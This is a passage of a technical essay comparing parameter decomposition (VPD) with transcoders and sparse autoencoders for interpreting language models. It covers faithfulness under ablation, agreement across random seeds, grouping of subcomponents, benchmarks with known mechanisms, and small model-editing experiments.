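### Testing under unfamiliar conditions

When transcoders replace all the MLPs and are trained together on the final output, each transcoder after the first can receive either the residual stream as the original model computed it or a version that already contains the earlier transcoders' errors. Bushnaq and colleagues call these the clean-input and error-propagating protocols. A third protocol, single-layer, replaces only one MLP at a time. Perfect copies of the MLPs would do about equally well under all three, because they would have no errors to pass on.

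They trained PLTs under each protocol and CLTs under the first two, then tested every model under all the protocols. The table shows the rise in loss for the PLTs and VPD.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| PLT, error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (clean-input) |
| PLT, clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (error-propagating) |
| PLT, single-layer | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all four replaced) |
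| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A rise of 0.42 means the model typically gives the correct next token about two-thirds of its former probability, and a rise of 3 means about a twentieth. The CLTs showed the same pattern as the PLTs. Overall, the transcoders did 3 to 20 times worse under a protocol they weren't trained on.

The likely reason is that later transcoders learn to compensate for errors in earlier ones. Suppose the first layer of a network outputs 10 and the second doubles it to 20. If the first transcoder always outputs 8, training on the final result will make the second multiply by 2.5, which gives 20 again. If the second transcoder then received the true value of 10, it would return 25. Together the two transcoders reproduce the network's output, but the second doesn't describe what the second layer does.

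*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a similar earlier finding that sparse autoencoders trained on a model's final output route computation differently from the original network. One variant also penalizes errors in later layers' activations.

This is the best evidence so far that VPD is more faithful than transcoders trained on the same objective, but I would discount it somewhat for several reasons.

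VPD's training resembles all of the tests. Each training step masks a random selection of the weight matrices, so VPD is trained on cases much like both full replacement and single-layer replacement, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out. Each transcoder was trained on only one of these. A fairer comparison would train transcoders on a random mixture of protocols and then test both methods on a protocol that neither was trained on.

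With VPD, replacing any one MLP raised the loss by at least 0.32, yet replacing all four raised it by only 0.42. If the increases added up, replacing all four would have raised it by at least 1.28. The errors in different layers must therefore overlap or partly cancel, and canceling would be a mild form of the compensation found in the transcoders.

The experiment is weaker evidence about transcoders as people normally use them. The large failures in the table come from transcoders trained on the final output. The CLTs behind Anthropic's attribution graphs instead learn to reconstruct each layer's true output, which gives them less opportunity to compensate for one another.

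Finally, VPD's own developers published the comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues credit co-author Bart Bussmann with training and evaluating the transcoders. Bussmann had designed sparse autoencoders, including the Matryoshka kind, so there is no reason to suspect careless work. But his co-authors had spent the whole project tuning their own method. Cao and colleagues, who had a competing method, found VPD weak, and both comparisons favored the method of the people who ran them.

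### How much of the model VPD recovers

VPD could beat transcoders and still not be faithful to the network. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how well the subcomponents of all 24 matrices reproduce the original model, which has a loss of 2.71. In this test, they left out the remainder, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents don't cover.

| Subcomponents present | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
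|---|---|---|
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss. For example, it reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training. Loss falls slowly late in training, so even the rise from 2.71 to 2.72 corresponds to nearly a fifth of the computing power used in training.

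The first row shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the right weights. The third row is more relevant to someone who wants a short explanation, since it keeps only the roughly 205 subcomponents that VPD marks as needed on each token. The resulting model is about as good as the original was an eighth of the way through its training. Random masks do better because they keep much of the material that VPD marks as unneeded, so some of that material must be useful.

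Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% that OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents recovered in GPT-4. VPD compares well, since it replaced the matrices of a whole model while the dictionary replaced activations at only one layer. But this is weak evidence, because GPT-4 is much larger and the comparison assumes that both models were trained about equally efficiently.

VPD looks less faithful under worst-case masks. The search for these masks can change only what VPD marks as unneeded. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

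A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. After 160 steps the masked model does much worse than this, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. For comparison, Goodfire reports that setting all the weight matrices to zero produces a divergence of about 67.

However, one result suggests that VPD's decomposed model follows the original model's intermediate steps about as well as the method allows, at least under random masks. VPD doesn't train on the model's hidden activations, but its error on them under these masks was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when Bushnaq and colleagues trained on them directly.

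### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness. Requiring complete robustness would rule out even some correct decompositions, because idle circuits cause interference.

They accept that the idle circuits are therefore slightly involved. Leaving these circuits out makes the description much shorter and keeps it mostly faithful, with errors only for rare combinations of masks and inputs. This is a reasonable tradeoff, and most scientific explanations involve a similar one.

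This doesn't justify dismissing the figure of 40.2, however, because the evaluation guards against such interference by sharing masks across the batch of 128 texts. The search still has thousands of values to adjust, so it may have partly fitted that batch. Researchers could check by applying the same masks to new texts. If the damage persisted, the fault would be systematic.

Part of the failure may come from subcomponents being smaller than whole mechanisms. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, the search can remove one and keep the other, although a fair test would scale them together. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this contributes to the failure.

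The number of search steps is a poor standard for faithfulness. It depends on the size of each step, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect deeper models to need more steps. They also describe their search as relatively primitive. A better search would find damaging masks in fewer steps, which would make the same decomposition look less faithful.

A usable standard has to name the masks that count, the texts, and the error it allows:

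$$\max_{m \in M}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(f(x|W),\, f(x|W'(m))\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

$M$ is the set of permitted masks, the average runs over texts $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable divergence. If $M$ contains every mask, the standard may be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest limiting $M$ to ablations that researchers are likely to perform. This makes the standard well defined, but only for a given purpose. A decomposition could be faithful enough for removing a model's knowledge of biology but not for predicting its behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

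Their argument about merging explanations suggests a less arbitrary choice of $M$. It could consist of the masks that keep everything needed on a text and on some collection of other texts. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for such merging.

Dictionary researchers face the same difficulty. Olah proposes comparing a transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, with the MLP's. At the repeated data point, each of the absolute-value network's first three outputs depends only on its own input, but the transcoder's memorizing latent makes each depend on all three inputs. When Olah penalized this mismatch, the latent largely disappeared.

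But Olah doesn't want a perfect match either. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian contains one large effect for the feature and nine small ones that are byproducts of superposition. A good transcoder should leave out the small ones, but nobody has said exactly where the cutoff should be.

Existing transcoders do not closely match the Jacobian of the MLP they imitate. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians. The latents that copy single neurons reached that figure alone. All the other latents together reached only about 0.05, so there is little sign that they capture the MLP's local behavior. Some of the shortfall may be harmless noise, but in the later layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as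 the whole transcoder did.

### A test with a known answer

Testing methods on networks whose mechanisms are known would avoid much of this dispute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a transformer built so that each MLP's output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. Researchers can therefore compare the directions a method finds with the true ones. In a first trial, a transcoder's directions had a 53% higher average cosine similarity to the true vectors than a sparse autoencoder's.

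The deciding experiment would add VPD to this trial. Advocates of each method would tune it without knowing the true parts, and the transcoders would train on a mixture of replacement protocols. The experiment would test whether each method recovers those parts and predicts the effect of removing one of them on new text. Because the true parts in this transformer are single neurons, the experiment should also include a network whose computations share neurons, such as the one Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built.

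If VPD were clearly better than transcoders at recovering the parts and predicting the ablations in both networks, transcoders would have to count as substitutes for the computation. If transcoders did equally well, the difference between their functional form and an MLP's would no longer be a reason to doubt their account of the MLP.

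## Whether a network has one correct set of parts

Many different decompositions could each describe a network's computation faithfully. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, activation methods have not yet produced a canonical way to divide a model into a small set of reusable mechanisms, partly because features can split. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to do better by decomposing weights. They call parameter components that meet all their requirements "strong candidates" for the network's true mechanisms.

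For some purposes, both approaches need parts that are more than products of the method. Suppose an auditor reports that a model has a single latent for deceptive answers, but a second dictionary trained on the same activations has three such latents, or none. The report would then describe the first dictionary as much as the model. A researcher who only wants to edit a model doesn't need the same parts from every run, because they can test the edit itself. But researchers do need parts that stay the same between runs if they want to claim that two behaviors share a mechanism or build a catalog of a model's parts that others can extend.

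Researchers can look for one correct set of parts by letting a method use more parts, starting it from different random numbers, or applying it to networks whose mechanisms they already know.

### Giving the method more room

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents available in their main decomposition. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. They also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and these used nearly all their latents at both sizes.

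The difference comes from how the methods are trained. A transcoder with a fixed number of active latents can use spare latents to describe narrower kinds of input, and nothing in its loss discourages this, but VPD's masks do. Suppose a mechanism doubles every activation in a plane, and a decomposition splits it into three pieces that read and write along directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. On the activation (1, 0), the first piece alone gives the right answer, (2, 0). Adding the second piece changes the output to (2.5, 0.87), which points the wrong way, and adding the third gives (3, 0), which is too large. VPD's training includes such combinations, so the other two pieces can't be counted as unimportant.

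The run at the original capacity is the main decomposition, for which Bushnaq and colleagues elsewhere give 9,972 live subcomponents. The larger count includes every subcomponent whose average importance is above one in a million, while the smaller count includes those active at least once per million tokens. These definitions alone can't explain the gap. Importance never exceeds 1, so a subcomponent with an average above one in a million must be active on more than one token in a million, and the smaller count should therefore include every subcomponent in the larger one. Bushnaq and colleagues don't reconcile the figures. The smaller count may ignore very weak activity, or it may cover only the MLP matrices, since transcoders replace only MLPs. In either case, the comparison between sizes is sound as long as all four counts used the same rule.

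A steady count is good evidence that VPD doesn't split parts just because it can, but weaker evidence that the number is a fact about the network, because the count also depends on other settings. Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting the frequency penalty too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. The count could also stay the same while the parts changed.

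To test whether the parts themselves split, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that parts write in runs of different sizes. They counted two parts as a match if the cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one match in the large one, while only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. Thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 gave qualitatively similar results.

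The 57% figure shows that the transcoder's latents split. The 2.7% figure is harder to interpret, because subcomponents with no match also count as not having split, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that similarity between VPD runs was generally low. The share of matched subcomponents that have several matches would be more informative.

### Changing the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random numbers from which training starts. To measure how far two runs agree, Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part in one run to the part in the other with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. They ran VPD five times and trained each kind of transcoder five times. Each transcoder dictionary had about 4,000 latents, with 16 active at a time.

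| What they compared | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on layer outputs | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 |
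| VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |

Transcoders trained in the usual way, on layer outputs, clearly agree best. But the figure of 0.28 for whole subcomponents exaggerates VPD's disadvantage. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions:

$$\cos(u v^\top,\, u' v'^\top) = \cos(u, u')\,\cos(v, v')$$

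If the read directions and the write directions each have a similarity of 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of only 0.25. Chance levels also differ between the two measures. Before training, two VPD runs scored about 0.13 on single directions and 0.01 on whole subcomponents, so the trained runs were about four times as similar as chance on the first measure and 23 times on the second. It is fairer to compare 0.81 with the single-direction score of about 0.5 than with the whole-subcomponent score of 0.28, but the gap is still large.

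The training target seems to account for much of this gap. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, agreed slightly less across runs than VPD's read and write directions did. Many different sets of parts can produce the same final output, for instance when later transcoders compensate for the errors of earlier ones. Fewer sets can reproduce each layer's output. This fits the view of Cao and colleagues that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that activations supply the missing constraint. If they are right, adding a local reconstruction loss to VPD should make its runs agree more, which would be easy to test.

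Bushnaq and colleagues have a reason not to train that way. A layer's activations include interference from superposition that has no effect on the output, so a method that reproduced them perfectly would also describe noise. Some of the extra agreement could therefore be about things the network doesn't use. Agreement alone is weak evidence that a network uses something, since principal component analysis normally returns the same directions every time whether or not the network uses them. The score of 0.81 is good evidence that the activations have a definite structure, but not that the network computes with the same units.

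### Seed dependence in sparse autoencoders

Dictionaries can also agree much less than these transcoder scores suggest. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the latents appeared in runs with different seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and several autoencoder designs. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders did, even at equal sparsity. They conclude that an autoencoder's latents are a useful way to divide activations but not a universal list of the features the model uses.

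In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 to see which latents fail to reappear across runs. They counted a latent as reappearing if another run had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, and the first group was larger.

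This is much better than 30%, but the two experiments used different models and very different dictionary sizes, so their results don't contradict each other. The matching procedure probably matters less than these differences. When Gerasimov and colleagues required each latent to have its own partner, they got nearly the same set of matches.

The unstable latents also had less effect on the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents more often referred to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while those of the stable ones more often referred to phrases and broader meanings.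 GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

However, when Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier on one run to recognize unstable latents by their directions, it worked almost as well on other runs. Unstable latents therefore occupy much the same region of activation space in each run, but each run divides that region differently. In an experiment with artificial data, where a set of true features was confined to a few dimensions, autoencoders recovered the right region but not the individual features.

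Researchers can make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the latents most likely to reappear, and trained the resulting dictionary a little further. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But further training moved some latents toward directions that reappear less often, which suggests that unstable directions can still help with reconstruction.

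Stability also provides a check that human judgment does not, because a latent can make sense to a reader even when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and others, who trained autoencoders on randomly initialized transformers and found latents with plausible descriptions.

### Could many decompositions be right?

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much VPD's low agreement between seeds matters. They suspect that a network may have a whole space of equally faithful parameter components rather than a single correct set of mechanisms. They argue that neural networks learn well partly because a task has many good solutions, so it would not be surprising if a network also had many good decompositions. The same may be true of dictionaries. They consider agreement between seeds desirable, but think mechanistic faithfulness is closer to what researchers want.

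The argument from learning is only suggestive, because it concerns how many sets of weights can solve a task, whereas a decomposition starts from one fixed set. Still, even a fixed set of weights can be divided in more than one way. Suppose one run divides the two-dimensional identity matrix along the horizontal and vertical axes, and another divides it along axes turned by 45 degrees. Each direction in the first run has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its best match in the second, and each rank-one piece has a similarity of 0.5 with its best match. Yet the pieces add up to the same matrix in both runs. If the network always uses the whole plane, neither pair of axes is more correct than the other, and only the complete matrix counts as a mechanism.

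If differences of this kind explained VPD's low agreement, grouping the subcomponents into complete components should have made the runs agree much more, but it raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. The small increase may be due to poor grouping, since Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully. It would help to compare the subspaces that related subcomponents span in different runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for unstable latents.

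The reply also depends on the different runs being equally faithful. The main decomposition fails under long searches for damaging masks, so some of the disagreement between runs may come from errors specific to each run. A decomposition that passed stricter tests might also be more reproducible.

Decompositions of the same four-layer model do agree on a much narrower problem. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied their targeted version of parameter decomposition to two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The method looks for subcomponents that explain the target prompts and puts the rest of each matrix into one large catch-all part. It also trains on ordinary text to keep the subcomponents from interfering where they aren't needed.

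Two runs with different seeds produced subcomponents with very similar read directions. The write directions were also similar, though somewhat less so in the query and key matrices. Vigouroux and Sharkey then decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents they had found for both prompts together, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions: 32 in both, 18 only for "numpy" and 19 only for "pandas". One would expect this overlap if the method had found the same reusable parts each time.

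These results suggest that dividing weights doesn't always lead to low agreement. But two short prompts produce few different activations, which leaves the subcomponents few directions to read, and this may be why the read directions agree so well. Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that their subcomponents cover only the part of activation space that the target prompts use, and so aren't identical to those from a full decomposition.

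### Where one component ends and the next begins

Even if two runs found identical subcomponents, researchers would still have to decide which ones belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the grouping with the lowest description length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in that group. A group is important when any of its subcomponents has an importance above a threshold, normally 0.01. As in Braun and colleagues' formula for description length, the first term favors merging subcomponents and the second favors keeping them separate.

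The researcher chooses $\alpha$, and the result depends heavily on it. For two subcomponents that are important equally often, merging lowers the cost if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $q$ is the share of one subcomponent's tokens on which the other is important too. With 10,000 groups, setting $\alpha$ to 1 merges two subcomponents that overlap on more than 13% of their tokens. Setting it to 10 raises the requirement to 60%, and setting it to 50 raises it to 88%. A pair that overlaps half the time is therefore one mechanism or two depending on $\alpha$. The algorithm also picks at random among the few cheapest merges at each step, to avoid getting stuck, so the grouping can vary even when the subcomponents and settings don't.

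The basic idea of grouping subcomponents that are important together has some support from toy networks. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compared ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together, using 20 published decompositions of small networks. It scored the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the expected grouping and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

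Grouping subcomponents by how strongly they were important at the same time scored 0.99. When Mayner converted the importance values to yes or no before grouping, the score was 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1 but 0.76 with a threshold of 0.01, the value Bushnaq and colleagues normally use. The best alternative, which used gradients and activations, scored 0.25.

All these scores depend on the researcher knowing how many groups there are. When Mayner averaged over a range of possible group counts, the best measure's lead over one that performed at chance fell from 1.00 to 0.48. The expected groupings are also somewhat doubtful, because they are based on the assumption that networks of this kind have one mechanism per function, which Bhagat and colleagues have questioned. In a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions whose groupings Mayner had built in, joint importance did no better than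 chance.

Mayner also suggests a way to choose the number of groups when the correct number is unknown, which is to measure how much a model's predictions change with only some groups active. In the four-layer language model, the predictions changed less with 1,024 groups than with 512, 2,048 or 4,096. Grouping by joint importance again did better than the alternatives. This criterion is less arbitrary than choosing $\alpha$ by hand, but the grouping that best preserves predictions with only some groups active may not be the one the network uses.

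### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers could test whether disagreement between runs is an error by using networks built or trained to compute in a known way. SPD recovered the correct columns almost exactly in toy models of superposition that have an undisputed answer. Other networks would be more demanding tests, but each has a different weakness.

A compiled transformer provides the most exact test, because the purpose of every weight is known. Tracr, a compiler released by Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. But these weights don't resemble trained weights, and the standard versions give each variable its own coordinates, which removes the problem of superposition. A compiled program may also carry out every step on every input, and one of VPD's developers expected the method to struggle in that situation. If VPD failed on such a program,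 that would reveal a real limit of the method, but it wouldn't show how VPD does on circuits that are used only occasionally.

InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with more natural weights. Its developers trained each one so that changing the activations of chosen parts has the effect a known program predicts, while the other parts have no role in the program. The chosen parts are mostly whole attention heads and MLPs, so the benchmark can test whether a method finds the right place in the network but not whether it divides a matrix correctly.

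Weight-sparse transformers, which OpenAI described in 2025, are trained on ordinary text or code with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, and for simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits are small enough for a person to follow. Researchers found these circuits through earlier analysis rather than specifying them in advance, so the circuits could be incomplete. Weight-sparse transformers are still the closest of the three to a real language model, but they may be easier to divide than an ordinary one because sparsity makes single neurons and weights natural parts.

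The most informative test would apply VPD and transcoders to such networks at several sizes and with several seeds, and compare each run with the known mechanisms and with the other runs. If VPD's runs found the known mechanisms and agreed with one another, its low agreement on the four-layer language model would probably reflect imperfect training. If the runs disagreed but all withstood worst-case masks, VPD's requirements would be too weak to single out one of several valid descriptions. If transcoders agreed with one another but missed the known mechanisms, their score of 0.81 would be weak evidence that they had found the correct parts.

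A program specifies steps and variables, not rank-one matrices, and two divisions of the same step can both be correct, like the two pairs of axes for the identity matrix. A fair score would therefore depend on whether a group of parts together carries out the step and whether removing the group has the effect expected from the program.

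## Whether the parts can be understood and used, and in large models

Researchers can accept a decomposition that isn't the only correct one if it helps them understand and change a model. So far, parameter decomposition has done this only in very small models. Sparse dictionaries work on the largest models, but simpler tools often do the same jobs better.

### What the parts respond to

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the intruder test on VPD's subcomponents and on transcoder latents, with a language model as the judge. They counted a VPD subcomponent as active only when it was causally important, not whenever it responded to the text. A subcomponent can respond strongly without affecting the output, for example because later parts of the network suppress its effect.

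VPD scored much higher when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1 than when they counted every value above zero. With the 0.1 cutoff, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained on layer outputs and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

The 0.1 cutoff is defensible. When the researchers ran the model with only the subcomponents above 0.1, its loss was 2.95, against 2.94 with all those above zero, so the weak values contribute very little. The comparison used BatchTopK transcoders, which already discard weak activations. But the published count of 205 subcomponents per token includes the weak values, so VPD's sparsity and intruder scores are based on different sets of subcomponents, and using 0.1 for both would make VPD look sparser.

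These good scores come from a four-layer model. In Cao and colleagues' tests on Gemma and Qwen, VPD stayed close to chance even with the cutoff.

An average intruder score can also hide a problem with frequently active parts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, point out that averaging over randomly chosen latents gives a rare latent as much weight as a common one, so a dictionary can score well even if its most frequently active latents make no sense. They tried weighting each latent by how often it is active. The test is hardly suitable for some of VPD's parts, such as the query subcomponent for previous-token attention, which is important in almost every text.

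Automatic labels have their own errors. Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label each of 10,000 subcomponents in about eight words, based on up to 30 examples. Two query subcomponents are active mainly just after the first token of a text, but their labels omitted this.

Parts that people can label may still be the wrong parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

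### Rewriting one subcomponent

A stricter test of understanding is whether researchers can change a model as they intend. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, predicting "o" instead of a bracket after the colon. Always predicting "o" after a colon would ruin ordinary text, so the edit had to apply only when the model had recognized an emoticon.

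In the second MLP matrix of the third layer, they found six subcomponents that are active on the first characters of emoticons and almost nowhere else. They picked one of the six, kept the direction $v$ that it reads, and replaced the direction $u$ that it writes:

$$W' = W - \Big(u + \alpha\,\frac{e_o}{\|e_o\|}\Big)v^\top$$

Here $e_o$ is the vector that the model's final matrix uses to compute the score for "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This subcomponent's reading, $v \cdot x$, is negative on emoticons, so the new write direction points away from $e_o$ to make the two minus signs cancel. If the reading is −2 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6 in the direction of $e_o$. If the reading is close to zero, it adds almost nothing.

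They compared this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to them. Each training example was the first character of an emoticon with the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the prediction of "o" after that character and penalized changes to the model's other predictions.

LoRAs trained on only ten examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby text, but larger side effects across the whole dataset. LoRAs trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit in both cases.

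The manual edit might therefore be worth using when labeled examples are scarce. But the comparison relied on the decomposition, because the researchers used the edited subcomponent to choose the LoRAs' training examples and to decide which tokens counted as emoticons. If a LoRA correctly changed an emoticon that the subcomponent had missed, the dataset-wide measure would count the change as a side effect.

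Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. But they used the first editing technique they tried. They suspect that some of the side effects arise in the layer between the edit and the output, and that choosing a better direction could avoid them.

### One number for German

In a follow-up, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, one of VPD's developers tried to destroy the same model's ability to predict German without harming its ability to predict English. The developer kept every subcomponent's directions fixed and trained only the factors that multiply a few subcomponents.

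The first attempt, which rescaled 16 subcomponents, often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well, because the developer had accidentally set the training procedure to protect only English. The labels suggested a remedy, since most of the 16 subcomponents responded to foreign languages in general and only one label mentioned German alone.

Rescaling that single subcomponent worked better. With about four German tokens of training data, it left the model guessing at German and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRAs needed 32 tokens to do the same. Rescaling left the model's French and Spanish almost unharmed, although nothing in the training protected them. LoRAs still damaged both languages when trained on 2,048 German tokens.

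The model got worse at Italian, apparently because the label was wrong and the subcomponent isn't purely German. The developer also admits that the comparison is "cheating" in a sense, since the decomposition and the labels had already used a lot of German text. A LoRA could presumably have preserved French too if someone had thought to include French in its training data. Labeled parts had the advantage of letting the developer see what had gone wrong and fix it.

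The best solution multiplied the subcomponent by a negative factor, which reverses its effect. VPD trains only with factors between 0 and 1, so success outside that range is some evidence that the subcomponent reflects real structure in the model.

A reader asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have done as well. The developer replied that there is no obvious equivalent, because an autoencoder's directions aren't directions in weight space, and that constantly subtracting a "German" vector might disturb texts in other languages. But researchers can limit the suppression to tokens where the autoencoder's latent is active. The post doesn't include this comparison, which would be a natural one.

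### Dictionaries against simple tools

In a more severe test of dictionaries in 2025, Smith and colleagues looked for a practical task on which sparse autoencoders might beat simpler methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts worded to get around the model's refusals (jailbreaks).

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which can use every number in an activation and might therefore rely on accidental features of its training data. Smith and colleagues expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to generalize better. They trained both kinds of probe with four jailbreaks, then tested them with two other jailbreaks and prompts from different datasets. To make the task harder, they included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

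The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe using one latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

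There are at least two possible explanations. The autoencoder may have failed to learn a concept that the model uses. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe works by combining many concepts and the autoencoder hasn't missed one. In both cases the autoencoder works less well than the probe for this task.

The autoencoder did help in one way, because its latents revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, which the team then removed. Removing them slightly favored the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods were about as good at spotting such problems. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that autoencoder probes did not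 consistently beat other probes even under difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues cite similarly disappointing results from using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models and to steer them.

Later work has done more to narrow the case for dictionaries than to reverse these findings. In October 2025, Goodfire described using autoencoder probes in production at the technology company Rakuten to detect personal information, so such probes are at least practical. Other successes have mostly been in discovery.

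No one has yet tested VPD in a comparable way. Its developers chose the tasks for both editing experiments, and in the first, a LoRA with enough data did better.

### Decomposing only part of what a model does

A full VPD decomposition is expensive. Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the cost by decomposing only what a model needs for chosen inputs, called the target data. They write each matrix as

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta\Big(W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top\Big)$$

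The last term is the catch-all component. On target data, a search for the worst masks can set $m_\Delta$ anywhere between 0 and 1, so the subcomponents must suffice without the catch-all. On other text, $m_\Delta$ is always 1. Training penalizes important subcomponents on both kinds of text but never penalizes the catch-all, so mechanisms that the target data doesn't need end up in the catch-all.

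The ordinary text is needed because the target data alone would not constrain what the subcomponents do along directions that those data never use. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model using two prompts and no other text, removing any of the subcomponents they found had heavy side effects.

Their largest experiment by amount of text targeted CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. Using about 7% of the computation of the full VPD decomposition, they found 1,638 subcomponents in the same four-layer model, compared with 9,972 in the full version. When they ran the model with these subcomponents alone, its predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tried, the divergence was 2 or more, and the model tended to repeat one word, such as "the" in English.

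The model's ability with CSS couldn't be erased by removing all 1,638 subcomponents, because many of them also matter elsewhere. But some were very specific, such as one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing subcomponents like this one made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages.

The 12-layer model has 85 million weights outside its embeddings. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 subcomponents that it uses to complete the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts with "np" and "pd". Deleting the subcomponents specific to a prompt removed its completion but barely changed the model's output on other text (a KL divergence below 0.01). They also swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, rescaling them to match. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np".

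This swap is better evidence than the emoticon edit because the researchers chose the two pairs in advance, tried no others, and predicted the result. The training also does not reward such exchanges. Still, short memorized phrases are easy cases. If a model stores a fact in several places, the method may find one copy and leave the rest in the catch-all, which would be a serious fault in a tool for removing knowledge. A rough check showed preliminary signs of this in the CSS decomposition.

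The savings also come from finding coarser parts, since the method can merge two pieces of a matrix that always act together on the target data. On the same two "import" prompts, the four-layer model uses 1,708 subcomponents of the full decomposition, while the targeted decomposition has only 77. Researchers also have to choose the inputs first, so the method can reveal an unexpected mechanism only if they already suspect where to look.

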